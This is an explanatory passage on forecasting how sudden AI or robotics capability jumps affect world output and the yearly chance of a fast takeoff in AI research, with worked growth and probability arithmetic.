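added world growth = field's share of output × rise in its output × share of the field that adopts the technology that year

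Rivière and Denain put the market for industrial robots at about $40 billion, warehouse robots at $10–15 billion, and cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion. Together these markets equal less than 0.1% of world output. But capable robots could do work that people do now, so current sales are the wrong measure of their potential economic effect. If physical work accounts for a quarter of world output, and a tenth of the workplaces that do it adopt robots in the first year and double their output, world output would grow by an extra 2.5% that year.

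Adoption could speed up later, but the robots would first have to be built. At $20,000 each, 100 million robots would cost $2 trillion, more than 30 times what F-Prime expects investors to put into all of robotics in 2026. A sudden laboratory breakthrough could therefore still affect the economy gradually.

For AI research, the right weight for a new ability is the share of research work it can do. Better robots would help build data centres and chip factories, but most AI research happens on computers. A sudden improvement in AI's ability to design experiments would matter much more, even if the field that produced it had almost no revenue.

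The gain also has to transfer beyond the tasks used to measure it. RE-Bench was meant to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research that involves millions of lines of code. A forecaster can check this by testing the system on work its developers didn't prepare it for, and by asking whether other laboratories can use the same method on other problems.

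Even if transfer is rare, the chances add up over many fields. Suppose 50 neglected fields each have a 10% chance of jumping in a given year, and one jump in 200 speeds up AI research enough to cause a fast takeoff. The chance of such a takeoff is then about 2.5% a year, or 22% over ten years. Nobody knows whether the true share of such jumps is one in 20 or one in 20,000. Each jump that doesn't speed up AI research should lower the estimate, but by Davidson's rule a handful would lower it only slightly.
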